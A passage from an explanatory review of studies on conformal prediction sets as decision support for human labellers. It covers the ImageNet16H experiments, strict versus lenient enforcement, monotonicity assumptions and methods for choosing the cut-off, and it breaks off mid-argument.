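Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues created the photographs for their own study, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). Their dataset, ImageNet16H, starts from 1,200 pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection, with 75 pictures for each of the sixteen labels. These labels combine 207 of ImageNet's much narrower ones, so people don't have to tell one breed of dog from another.

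The task would be easy without noise, so Steyvers and colleagues made it harder with *phase noise*. Any picture can be broken down into waves of light and dark, with broad waves for the large shapes and fine ones for the detail. Phase noise keeps the strength of every wave but shifts it sideways by a random amount. Edges appear where many waves line up, so these shifts turn the outlines of objects into ripples and smudges. The noise level is the largest shift allowed, in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full wave. At level 110, a wave can move by almost a third of its length in either direction.

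Steyvers and colleagues made four versions of each picture, at noise levels 80, 95, 110 and 125. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, who each labelled 200 pictures without help. People were less accurate when the pictures were noisier. A simple rule that combined one person's answer with one classifier's, ignoring how confident either was, roughly shows the size of the drop. Averaged over five classifiers, the rule was right 89.5% of the time at level 80, 85.8% at level 95, 76.9% at level 110 and 63.6% at level 125. Part of this drop comes from the classifiers, which are also less accurate on noisier pictures.

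Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used only pictures at level 110, because people often, but not always, get these right. A support system would have little to improve on much clearer pictures.

The choice of noise level also gave the AI an advantage of almost nine points in accuracy over the people. The AI was VGG-19, a neural network design from the mid-2010s, which Steyvers and colleagues had trained further on noisy pictures. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that people were more accurate than the classifiers at level 80.

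People and classifiers also tend to misclassify different pictures. At level 80, Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between the confidence of two people labelling the same picture, but only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. For some pictures, all six people who saw them gave the right answer with high confidence, while at most one of the five classifiers was right. Lenient enforcement should help most with pictures like these, because a person could recognise the object after the classifier had ruled it out.

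### Every possible set for every photograph

Because conformal prediction sets are nested, VGG-19 can produce only sixteen non-empty sets for a photograph: its top label, its top two, and so on up to the full list. With 1,200 photographs, that makes 19,200 pairs of a photograph and a set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez covered all the pairs with 715 questionnaires. They recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and collected 194,407 answers, or about 71 per person. They released the answers as the ImageNet16H-PS dataset.

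With these answers, anyone can work out how accurate people would be at a given cut-off without running a new experiment. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez picked 120 photographs at random as the calibration set. For each cut-off, they looked up which set each of the other 1,080 photographs would get, then averaged the answers that people had given to exactly those pairs. (They used the same answers to test ways of searching for the best cut-off.)

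Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe a separate consent form for each version, but they don't describe random assignment, so the strict group could have scored higher because it happened to be better at recognising noisy objects. The two groups can be compared on the questions that offered all sixteen labels, where the versions are practically the same task. The strict group was right on 76.0% of those questions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, reanalysed the lenient answers and found 77.1%, close to the 76.5% that Steyvers and colleagues' participants scored on the same photographs. The lenient group was therefore at least about as able as the strict one, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain why it did worse with shorter sets.

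The two groups probably differed a lot in size. Giacchetta and colleagues describe the lenient data as sixteen answers per photograph, one for each set size, or 19,200 answers in total. That would leave about 175,000 for the strict version, or roughly nine for every pair of photograph and set size. The lenient results are therefore much noisier.

### How accurate people were

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot accuracy against α, the tolerated miss rate, for the strict and lenient versions, but don't report the values at the best point of either curve. People are more accurate with the strict version at all competitive values of α. The curves meet at large values of α because more sets are empty, and both versions offer the full list when a set is empty.

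Giacchetta and colleagues give figures for the lenient version at three values of α. They calculated accuracy on 241 of the photographs and counted set sizes for all 1,200.

| α | Sets with one label | Sets with 2 to 15 labels | Full list of sixteen | Accuracy when free to leave the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67.0% | 32.8% | 0.2% | 85.5% |
| 0.02 | 61.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.01 | 55.3% | 12.4% | 32.3% | 80.5% |

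Unaided people were right on 77.2% of the same 241 photographs, so prediction sets helped even when people could ignore them. The sets helped most at α = 0.05, where almost every set narrowed the choice. At α = 0.01, nearly a third of the photographs came with the full list, which gave people no help.

The lenient users' accuracy of 85.5% is based on one answer for each of 241 photographs, so it has a sampling error of about four points either way. That is too large to tell whether they beat the classifier's 84.8%. Strict accuracy at α = 0.05 was probably somewhat higher than 85.5%, since the strict curve is above the lenient one, but it could not exceed the coverage of about 95%.

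In the strict version, the classifier alone decides the answer when the set contains a single label. The table also shows that this happens for two-thirds of the photographs at α = 0.05. The best α may be a different value, but most sets contain a single label at all three values in the table.

### Gains and rescues

At any given cut-off, strict and lenient enforcement differ in two ways. When the set contains the true label, strict enforcement may make people more accurate, for example by stopping them from leaving the set. Call the difference in accuracy on these cases the *gain*. When the set lacks the true label, strict users are always wrong, but lenient users sometimes pick the right answer from outside. Call the share of these cases in which they do so the *rescue rate*. Then:

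**strict accuracy − lenient accuracy = coverage × gain − (1 − coverage) × rescue rate**

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 answers and a coverage of 95%.

| | Right answers, strict | Right answers, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| True label in the set (950 answers) | 874 | 855 |
| True label missing (50 answers) | 0 | 10 |
| All 1,000 answers | 874 | 865 |

When the set contains the true label, strict users are right in 92% of cases and lenient users in 90%, a difference of 19 answers. In the 50 cases where the set omits the true label, lenient users still answer 10 correctly, while strict users cannot answer any correctly. Overall, strict users get nine more answers right, a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

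A small gain in accuracy on sets that contain the true label can outweigh many rescues, because at 95% coverage these sets outnumber the others by 19 to one. If lenient users rescued half of the cases with a missing label, a gain of 2.6 percentage points would cancel this out. If they rescued every case, the gain would need to be 5.3 points.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez make a simpler comparison. Among the lenient answers, they counted the rescues and the *failures*, meaning wrong answers given when the set contained the true label. Failures outnumbered rescues at every cut-off, which they conclude is why the lenient version did worse.

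The comparison is suggestive, but it overstates the harm of leniency. Many failures are ordinary mistakes, such as choosing "cat" for a dog when the set contains both, and people make these under strict enforcement too. In the example, when the set contains the true label, lenient users fail 95 times and strict users fail 76 times, so only the difference of 19 counts against leniency. If strict users had failed 90 times, they would have given 860 right answers to the lenient users' 865. Lenient enforcement would then have been more accurate, even though its 95 failures far exceed its 10 rescues.

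In the notes to their code, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe the count of failures differently, as answers from outside a set that contained the true label. This would be a better measure, because such answers are always wrong and strict enforcement makes them impossible. It would still overstate the benefit of strict enforcement, since some people who had to stay in the set would pick another wrong label from it. Comparing accuracy directly avoids this problem, because the comparison already includes every gain and every rescue. It is therefore the stronger evidence that people were more accurate under strict enforcement, and the counts only help to explain why.

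A plausible explanation is that people too often left sets that contained the true label. Suppose that people who would stay in the set anyway give the same answers in both versions. Then, on these sets, strict enforcement raises accuracy by the share of people who would otherwise leave, multiplied by their chance of picking the true label when they have to stay. If 4% would leave and three-quarters of them would pick correctly when made to stay, the gain is three percentage points. At 95% coverage, lenient users would have to answer correctly in 57% of the cases where the set lacks the true label to offset this gain. If a set contains only the true label, strict enforcement corrects every departure.

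### Did the design favour the strict version?

Lenient users had to take an extra step, through the "Other" option, to choose a label outside the set. This probably discouraged some people from leaving sets that lacked the correct label, which would lower their accuracy, but also from leaving sets that contained it, which would raise their accuracy. The net effect is unclear.

The mixture of sets is a more serious concern. Each set size was equally common across the 19,200 pairs, so only one pair in sixteen had a single label. A working system with α = 0.05 would show a single label two-thirds of the time. The single-label sets were also less reliable than they would be in practice. A working system shows a single label only when the classifier strongly favours it, but the experiment could show one with any photograph, even when the classifier was close to guessing. Across all the photographs,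 the single label was wrong about 15% of the time.

Unless individual questionnaires differed a lot from the whole, people saw many short sets that were visibly wrong. Users who could leave the set may have learned to distrust short sets and then left good ones more often than users of a real system would. They also had little chance to learn when a set was likely to be wrong, because each person answered only about 71 questions and the sets followed no single cut-off.

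A second experiment avoids both problems. Giacchetta and colleagues recruited 278 people in the UK through Prolific and kept 273 in the final sample. Each person labelled 20 photographs from the same collection at level 110. Some photographs came with a prediction set, always the one for α = 0.05. The screen showed all sixteen labels and highlighted those in the set in light blue, so choosing a label outside the set took no extra step. Half of the participants could request sets, up to a limit. For the others, a trained model chose which photographs came with a set. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

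On the photographs that the researchers compared, people mostly stayed in the set, choosing an answer outside it 6% to 9% of the time, depending on the condition. Only 86 of 1,827 sets (4.7%) lacked the true label, so even if people left all 86, they must also have left some sets that contained the right answer.

Giacchetta and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the classifier's top label had replaced people's answers whenever the model showed them a set. Accuracy in that group would have risen from 80% to 82%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.058). The improvement was statistically significant for sets with a single label, where replacing the person's answer with that label gives the same result as strict enforcement.

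This is a partial replication with new participants, a different screen and realistic sets. It supports the idea that people lose accuracy by overruling single labels that are usually right. It does not test strict enforcement on longer sets, because no participant was required to answer from a longer set.

### Other tasks, better classifiers and specialists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez conclude in their published abstract that, for systems based on prediction sets, "limiting experts' level of agency leads to greater performance". In an earlier version, they wrote only that such systems "may offer greater performance". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, since all of it comes from crowd workers labelling one collection of photographs at one noise level. De Toni and colleagues have simulated experts at all four noise levels, but a simulation can't show when real people would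 want to leave the set.

The collection also has some doubtful labels. Before their experiment, Giacchetta and colleagues removed 21 of 241 photographs as potentially ambiguous, including pictures of vases that ImageNet labels as bottles. In the lenient version, a user who sees a vase may reject "bottle" and look for a better label, which counts as an error. In the strict version, a user whose set contains only "bottle" has to choose it and is marked correct. A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels can learn such quirks, so part of the strict version's advantage may come from steering people towards the dataset's conventions. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

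VGG-19 was already an old design when the experiment took place, and a better classifier would probably strengthen the case against letting people leave the set. If its sets were short and included the correct label 99% of the time, a half-point accuracy gain on those sets would offset the loss of correct answers that people would otherwise give on almost 50% of the remaining sets. But such a classifier would also produce mostly single-label sets, so strictly enforcing them would come close to letting the AI decide alone.

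The result could reverse for specialists. Suppose that doctors leave a good set only 1% of the time and would always pick the right diagnosis if they had to stay. Strict enforcement then raises their accuracy on good sets by one percentage point, which at 95% coverage makes up for a rescue rate of only 19%. Doctors who recognised the missing diagnosis more often than that would be more accurate if they were free to leave. Practice with feedback could do the same for non-specialists, if it taught them to leave good sets less often and bad ones more often. The experiments with noisy photographs don't show whether specialists would be more accurate under strict enforcement, because the gain and the rescue rate both depend on how well people can tell a good set from a bad one.

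## How does the number of options change accuracy?

Under strict enforcement, overall accuracy is coverage multiplied by accuracy when the true label is in the set. As sets grow, coverage rises and this accuracy usually falls. The table uses invented figures for a task with sixteen labels, in which every set has the same number of options.

| Options in each set | Coverage | Accuracy when the true label is in the set | Overall accuracy |
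|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Three | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| All sixteen | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Adding a second option raises coverage by 15% and lowers accuracy on the covered cases by 8%, so overall accuracy rises. Adding a third lowers overall accuracy, because coverage rises by only 3% while accuracy on the covered cases falls by 4%. In 1,000 cases, the third option adds the true label to the set in 30 more cases, yet the number of right answers drops from 846 to 836. People must therefore have answered between 10 and 40 fewer cases correctly among the 920 that two options already covered, depending on how many of the 30 new cases they got right.

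Coverage gains shrink because the classifier adds labels in order of their scores, so each new label is usually less likely than the last to be the true one. The losses depend on how tempting people find the new label.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of decision-maker. An "expert verifier" picks the true label whenever the set contains it, so accuracy equals coverage and adding labels never lowers it. A "random guesser" picks each label in the set with equal probability. With the coverage figures in the table, the verifier would be most accurate with all sixteen labels and the guesser with only one, since the guesser's accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.46 with two. Accuracy peaks at an intermediate number of options only for people who can often tell the true label from the others but sometimes fail.

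The designer chooses α rather than a fixed number of options, such as two, because conformal prediction produces sets of varying size. The same trade-off applies, since a smaller α gives higher coverage but larger sets.

### Two assumptions about smaller sets

Under both of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's monotonicity assumptions, removing wrong labels does no harm, but the two assumptions rule out different things.

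*Interventional monotonicity* concerns averages. Take any photograph and two sets that both contain its true label, where the larger set has all the labels of the smaller one and some more. The assumption is that, across experts:

**chance of a right answer with the smaller set ≥ chance of a right answer with the larger set**

If experts' choices satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing a wrong label can only raise the share of answers that go to the true one.

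*Counterfactual monotonicity* assumes that if an expert answers correctly with the larger set, the same expert would also have answered correctly with the smaller one on that occasion, with everything else unchanged. Experts can still be erratic from one day to the next. The assumption rules out only cases where the extra options themselves lead an expert to the right answer.

Imagine two experts, Anna and Ben, who look at a noisy photograph of a truck.

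| | Choosing from truck and car | Choosing from truck, car and boat |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | truck (right) | boat (wrong) |
| Ben | car (wrong) | truck (right) |

Anna answers correctly with the smaller set, but the extra option in the larger set tempts her into a wrong answer. Ben wrongly chooses "car" from the smaller set, but seeing "boat" in the larger one makes him check for wheels, and he notices how high the cab is and answers correctly. Half of the answers are right with either set, so interventional monotonicity holds, but Ben violates counterfactual monotonicity. If three-quarters of all experts were like Anna and the rest like Ben, accuracy would be 75% with the smaller set and 25% with the larger one, so the average would strongly favour the smaller set even though a quarter of the experts did worse with it.

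An experiment can't check the stronger assumption, because once Ben has answered with three options, his memory of the photograph affects any second answer. Researchers can give the two sets to different people and compare the averages, but different patterns can produce the same averages. Accuracy would also be 50% with both sets if half the experts were right with either set and the other half were wrong with either, and in that case counterfactual monotonicity would hold.

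Averages do provide some evidence. If people did better on average with the larger set, some of them would have to be like Ben, which would refute both assumptions. Anyone like Ben is wrong with the smaller set, so if 90% of people are right with it, at most 10% can be like him. Designers care about the stronger assumption because it lets them infer from one answer how the same expert would have done with other sets, which speeds up the search for a good cut-off.

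### Accuracy can dip and recover

Neither assumption guarantees that accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls. De Toni and colleagues show this with a case in which labels 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They describe the expert with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often an expert gives each answer for each true label. Working unaided, this expert answers as follows:

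| True label | Answers 1 | Answers 2 | Answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | never |
| 3 | 40% | never | 60% |

The expert confuses label 1 with both of the other labels but never confuses those two with each other. De Toni and colleagues assume that removing a label does not change the odds between the remaining ones. With the set {1, 2}, the expert is therefore right 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.40) = 33% of the time when the true label is 1. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

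| True label | Probability | Accuracy with {1} | Accuracy with {1, 2} | Accuracy with {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Overall | | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Adding label 2 to the set gains 0.21 in accuracy, because the expert can now answer correctly when 2 is true. But it loses 0.27 when 1 is true, because the expert could not get those cases wrong before and now usually chooses 2. Adding label 3 gains another 0.15 and loses only 0.05, because adding label 2 already caused most of the errors when 1 is true, and label 3 causes none when 2 is true.

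In this example, adding labels to a set that already contains the true label never makes the expert more likely to choose that label, so interventional monotonicity holds throughout. Accuracy dips because the second label is much more confusing than the third, relative to the coverage each adds. The example is extreme, as the expert recognises label 1 less often than someone guessing among three options would. It also describes a single case, whereas a system's accuracy is an average over many cases, so peaks in some may hide dips in others. Still, a designer who saw accuracy drop with slightly longer sets could not be sure that even longer ones would be worse.

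### Accuracy by set size on the noisy photographs

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested interventional monotonicity with the answers that crowd workers gave under strict enforcement. They had too few answers to compare set sizes for each photograph separately, so they sorted the photographs into five equal groups by difficulty, measured by the share of correct answers. They also split the workers into a more accurate and a less accurate half. They calculated accuracy at each set size, counting only sets that contained the true label and leaving out singletons, where accuracy is always 100%.

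In the three harder groups of photographs, both halves of the workers were more accurate with smaller sets. In the two easier groups, almost all answers were right whatever the set size. A smaller set therefore brings almost no benefit for the easier photographs, and if it leaves out the true label, a near-certain right answer becomes a wrong one.

This is good evidence that longer sets made the task harder, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for every photograph, as its definition requires. A group average could hide some photographs on which people did better with more options.

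The comparison also uses different photographs for different set sizes. A two-label set can contain the true label only if the classifier ranks that label first or second, while the full list always contains it. The averages for short sets therefore leave out the photographs that the classifier got badly wrong. If people also find those photographs harder, short sets will look better than they are. Grouping the photographs by difficulty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because each group covers a fifth of the photographs and difficulty still varies within it.

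The measure of difficulty also has a flaw. As Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe it, it counts all the answers to a photograph, including the inevitably wrong ones from sets without the true label. If the classifier ranks the true label fifth, the four shortest sets all lack it, so a photograph that people recognise easily could end up in a harder group because of the classifier's mistake.

### When set size follows difficulty

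The experiment with noisy photographs paired every photograph with every set size, so the photographs shown with long sets were no harder than the others. In a working system, the classifier produces long sets when it is unsure, so long sets tend to accompany harder cases. Lower accuracy on long sets may then reflect harder cases, the difficulty of choosing among more options, or both.

Cresswell and colleagues recruited people online and let them choose answers outside the prediction set. Participants were less accurate and slower on cases with larger sets. But a control group that saw no sets was also less accurate and slower on the same cases, so the cases themselves account for much of the pattern. The sets helped most when they contained a single label.

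They also varied the sets while keeping the task and the classifier the same. Two groups of fifty people judged the emotion in Reddit comments, with ten possible labels. The first group's sets averaged 2.49 labels, and they were right 59.1% of the time. The second group's sets averaged 2.77 labels, and they were right 56.9% of the time. The difference could easily be chance. The two groups did about equally well at any given set size, but the second had fewer sets with only one label, which suggests that the number of single-label sets can matter more than the average size.

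*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with much longer sets. In it, 600 people recruited online labeled photographs from 1,000 possible labels, and 150 of them saw prediction sets. They could also search for labels outside the set. On photographs that were hard for the classifier, people were right 74.2% of the time when sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. The set included the correct label for 90% of the photographs in both groups, so missing labels don't explain the drop. But each group had only ten photographs, and those with longer sets may have been harder for people too.

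Accuracy did not drop in the same way on hard photographs that the researchers had corrupted with effects such as blur, frost and snow. People who worked without AI provide a useful comparison here:

| Average set size, hard corrupted photographs | Right without AI | Right with a prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 51.1% |

The photographs with longer sets happened to be much easier for people to recognise. Sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled accuracy, while sets of about 91 gave no benefit. The steady accuracy therefore doesn't show that longer sets are harmless, but ten photographs in each row are too few to tell how much of the difference in benefit is due to length.

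### Reading a set as a signal

A smaller prediction set leaves experts fewer options, and the set's size can also signal how unsure the AI is. A doctor who sees two diseases on the list instead of the usual one might order another test, even if having fewer diseases to choose from doesn't make the diagnosis easier. For experts who must choose from the set, this signal can affect only how carefully they choose, while those who may answer outside it can also use the signal to decide whether to trust the set.

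Set size is a coarse signal of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) points out that with K labels, set size can express only K levels of uncertainty, and that nobody has formalised how it relates to the ambiguity of the case itself. Set size also depends on α, so a reader needs to know what size is normal for the system.

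In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe several ways people might use a prediction set. A person might check their own answer against it, choose only from its labels, or treat its labels as equally likely. The last approach can mislead, because the set does not show which labels are more credible. For example, if a photograph scores 0.84 for "bear" and 0.10 for "dog", someone using this approach would consider the two equally likely when shown a set containing both.

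Participants' descriptions of their strategies suggest that these habits vary. Among the 150 people who saw sets in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them. About 23% formed their own idea first and checked it against the set, and 10% consulted the set only when they were stuck. The screen listed labels in order of the classifier's confidence. Of the 26 people who said they trusted the predictions, half concentrated on the top labels, so they used information that an unordered set would not provide.

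In the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage: 95% of the time when coverage was 94%, 92% when it was 92%, and 99% when it was 98%. They may have used a set's size to judge whether to trust it, but they also saw the coverage on screen and learned the correct answer after every case. The matching rates also don't show that people chose answers outside the set when it lacked the correct one. Someone who rejected 5% of sets at random would match a coverage of 95% and gain very little.

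Shorter lists do not reliably save time. Cresswell and colleagues found that sets made people clearly faster at choosing which of 20 categories a name in a Wikipedia sentence belonged to. When people labelled everyday objects, the difference could have been due to chance, and when they labelled emotions, those without sets were slightly faster on average. Sets with only one answer saved the most time. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where sets could contain dozens of labels, people with sets took slightly longer than people without AI. Everyone in these timing comparisons could choose any label, so the sets gave people more to read without reducing the number of answers they could choose. Requiring people to choose from the set might save more time, but neither experiment tested this.

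## How is the best cut-off found?

With m calibration cases, the designer has only m different cut-offs to choose from. In the crowd-worker experiment, which used 120 calibration photographs, these run from α = 0.992, where almost every set is empty, to α = 0.008, where the sets are longest. The designer looks for the cut-off that gives experts the highest average accuracy, regardless of which cases they get right. Even that cut-off can lead an expert to answer wrongly on a case they would have got right alone, as Straitouri and colleagues point out in their work on harm.

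A computer can work out coverage and set sizes for every cut-off without involving any experts. The experts' accuracy is harder to work out because it also depends on how they choose from the sets, and nobody has used the system yet. If people are right about 85% of the time, measuring their accuracy to within two percentage points takes about 1,200 answers for each cut-off, so testing 120 cut-offs separately would take almost 150,000.

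Straitouri and colleagues avoid collecting people's answers for every cut-off by predicting them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collect real answers but use each one to judge many cut-offs.

### Predicting choices from unaided answers

The prediction method, published in 2023, starts from the experts' confusion matrix for the full list of labels. To predict choices from a shorter list, Straitouri and colleagues use the *multinomial logit model*, a standard tool in research on choice. The model gives each option a number u for its appeal and makes the chance of choosing it proportional to e^u. They set u to the logarithm of the matching entry in the confusion matrix, so the exponential and the logarithm cancel out. This leaves the rule that follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, in which the predicted chance of a right answer is the unaided share of right answers divided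 by the unaided share of all answers that are in the set.

Suppose experts who see a cat answer "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "bear" 10%. With the set {cat, dog}, the model predicts they will be right 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 67% of the time. With {cat, bear}, it predicts 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 86%. Both sets have two labels, but the second leaves out "dog", the label experts most often mistake for "cat".

To rate a cut-off, the designer needs a second batch of cases with known answers, called the *estimation set*. For each case, the computer builds the prediction set and records the predicted chance of a right answer, or zero if the set lacks the true label. It then averages these values. The table shows this calculation for two cut-offs and three invented photographs of cats.

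| Photograph | Set at the lower cut-off | Predicted accuracy | Set at the higher cut-off | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | cat, dog | 0.67 | cat, dog, bear | 0.60 |
| Second cat | cat, bear | 0.86 | cat, bear | 0.86 |
| Third cat | dog | 0 | dog, cat | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.51 | | 0.71 |

The higher cut-off is better here because it restores the correct answer for the third cat and lowers accuracy only slightly on the first. The full search repeats the calculation for all m cut-offs and keeps the one with the highest average accuracy. Nobody has to use the system during the search, because the confusion matrix comes from answers experts gave without it.

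The averages are only estimates, because the estimation set is a sample. If it contains m cases, like the calibration set, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within this margin of the true value:

**margin = √(log(m/δ) ÷ 2m)**

The logarithm contains m/δ instead of 1/δ because the margin has to hold for all m cut-offs at once. In the worst case, the estimate for the chosen cut-off is one margin too high and the estimate for the best one is one margin too low, so the chosen cut-off is at most two margins worse than the best. With 1,200 cases and δ = 0.1, this gap is 12.5 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. Reducing it to one point would take about 300,000 cases. Straitouri and colleagues call the bound conservative, and in their simulations the cut-off they found did almost as well as the best one.

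The bound accounts only for random variation in which cases are sampled for estimation, and it holds only if the choice model is correct. If real people choose differently from the model, a larger estimation set makes the predictions more stable but no more accurate.

The same search can compare other families of sets. Straitouri and colleagues describe a version with a second cut-off that removes labels with suspiciously high scores, which could help when a weak classifier is sometimes confidently wrong. The search is much larger, since 1,200 calibration cases allow about 720,000 pairs of cut-offs, but a computer can still compare them all.

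### How much the simulated experts gained

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method entirely on simulated experts. In one set of tests, they generated artificial tasks with ten labels and varied the accuracy of the expert and the classifier. The table shows the simulated expert's accuracy with the system.

| Expert alone | With a 30% accurate classifier | With a 50% accurate classifier | With a 70% accurate classifier | With a 90% accurate classifier |
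|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

In every combination but one, the expert using the system was more accurate than either the expert or the classifier alone. The exception was the best expert with the worst classifier, where the system brought no measurable gain and no loss. The gains hardly depended on the amount of calibration data. Averaged over experts and tasks, accuracy rose by 47.6% of its unaided level with 160 calibration cases and by 48.7% with 1,200. The gains were larger with more labels, reaching 69% with 100 labels and 400 calibration cases.

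The second test used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs with ten possible labels and about 50 human answers per photograph. People working alone were right 94.7% of the time, and three classifiers between 92.8% and 96.4%. With the system, the simulated expert was right between 98.7% and 99.0% of the time, making about four-fifths fewer errors than people working alone.

These gains are probably larger than real people would achieve. In the artificial tasks, the simulated expert's mistakes are spread almost evenly over all the wrong labels. With ten labels, an expert who is right half the time picks each wrong label only about 6% of the time, so a set with the true label and one wrong label raises accuracy to about 90%. Real people's mistakes cluster on a few similar labels, which a classifier is likely to leave in the set.

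In the simulation, all photographs with the same true label are also equally hard for the expert. When Straitouri and colleagues used separate confusion matrices for easy, medium and hard photographs in CIFAR-10H, the simulated expert's accuracy fell slightly, to between 98.1% and 98.7%.

Both tests used the same kind of model to choose the cut-off and to generate the answers used to score it. The results therefore show that the search works if people behave as the model assumes, but give little evidence about whether people actually behave that way.

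The simulations also suggest that better experts should get larger sets, since the best α was smaller for experts who were more accurate alone. This makes sense because a good expert loses more when the true label is missing and is less easily misled by extra options. A single cut-off for a mixed group of experts is therefore a compromise.

### Learning from people while they use the system

The 2024 method, *counterfactual successive elimination*, works without a model of how experts choose. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built it from a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards and uses the results to pick better ones. The options are the m cut-offs, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Regret* is the expected number of right answers lost during the search, compared with using the best cut-off from the start.

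The ordinary version, *successive elimination*, tries every remaining cut-off once, each on a new case. It then calculates each cut-off's average accuracy and a margin of √(2·log T ÷ n), where T is the number of cases planned for the search and n is the number of results for that cut-off. It discards any cut-off whose average plus the margin is below another cut-off's average minus the margin, then repeats the process with the rest. With 120 cut-offs, the first pass takes 120 answers.

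One answer can reveal more than that. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives a similar example from pricing. A customer who buys a song at one price would also have bought it at any lower price, and one who refuses would also have refused any higher price, so the shop learns about many prices from one offer.

With prediction sets, the inferences come from nesting and from counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that extra wrong options never lead an expert to the right answer. The search works as follows:

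1. Take the middle cut-off among those that don't yet have a result in this pass, and use it to build a set for a new case.
2. Have an expert choose from the set, and compare the answer with the true label.
3. Work out what would have happened with other cut-offs, which settles at least half of those without a result.
4. Repeat with a new case, and possibly a new expert, until every remaining cut-off has a result.
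5. Discard the cut-offs that are clearly worse than another one, using the same rule as ordinary successive elimination, and start the next pass.

### One success and one failure

Suppose there are seven cut-offs and the first photograph shows a dog. The search tries the fourth cut-off, and the person chooses from cat, dog, bear and bird. The table shows what can be inferred from the answer "dog" or "cat".

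| Cut-off | Set | Result if the person answers "dog" | Result if the person answers "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | cat | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | cat, dog | right | unknown |
| 3 | cat, dog, bear | right | unknown |
| 4 (tried) | cat, dog, bear, bird | right | wrong |
| 5 | the same four and elephant | unknown | wrong |
| 6 | the same five and chair | unknown | wrong |
| 7 (highest) | the same six and clock | unknown | wrong |

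If the person answers "dog", counterfactual monotonicity implies that they would also have answered "dog" with the shorter sets at cut-offs 2 and 3. The set at cut-off 1 doesn't contain "dog", so they would have been wrong there. They might have answered wrongly with the longer sets at cut-offs 5 to 7, so those cut-offs still have no result. The search next tries cut-off 6, the middle one, on a new photograph.

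If the person answers "cat", the same assumption implies that they would also have answered wrongly with the longer sets at cut-offs 5 to 7. They would again have been wrong at cut-off 1, because its set doesn't include "dog". Only the results at cut-offs 2 and 3 are unknown, since a shorter set might have helped.

A person can also fail because the true label is missing from the set. If the photograph shows an elephant and the set at cut-off 4 doesn't include "elephant", the person must fail. They would also fail with any shorter set, because the sets are nested and the shorter ones don't include "elephant" either. This inference needs no assumption about how people think, but it does require that people be strictly limited to the set, since someone who could choose a label outside it might still have answered "elephant".

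The inferences from counterfactual monotonicity are less certain. If the person noticed the dog only because "bird" was on the list, they might have failed with the sets at cut-offs 2 and 3, but the search would still record a success for each.

### How much faster the search should be

Each answer settles at least half of the cut-offs that still lack a result, so a pass takes about log₂ m answers instead of m. With 120 cut-offs, that is at most seven answers instead of 120. The bounds on regret after t cases, leaving out constant factors, are:

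- **ordinary successive elimination:** √(m·t·log T)
- **counterfactual successive elimination:** √(t·log m·log T)

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call this an exponential improvement because log m replaces m. Both terms appear under a square root, so the practical difference is smaller. For m = 120, if log m is taken as seven, the number of answers in a pass, the new bound is about a quarter of the old one. For m = 1,200, it is about a tenth.

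In both bounds, regret grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the average loss per case shrinks as the search goes on. Neither bound is useful for a short search. With the constants from the proof, the new bound on regret is about 1,300 right answers for a search of 1,080 cases, although such a search can lose at most 1,080.

The discarding rule is also slow. If T is 1,080, it can't discard any cut-off, however bad, until each has at least 56 results. The ordinary version would never discard any, because 1,080 answers would give it only nine results for each of 120 cut-offs. The counterfactual version reaches 56 results per cut-off after about 390 answers. By the end, it has roughly 155 results for each and a margin of about 30 percentage points, so it can discard only cut-offs whose average is about 60 points or more below the best, and it can't separate the good ones.

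There is a further problem with the way the search records its inferences. The proof treats the results for each cut-off as if they came from a random sample of cases, but whether a case counts towards a cut-off can depend on whether the person succeeded. Suppose only two cut-offs remain:
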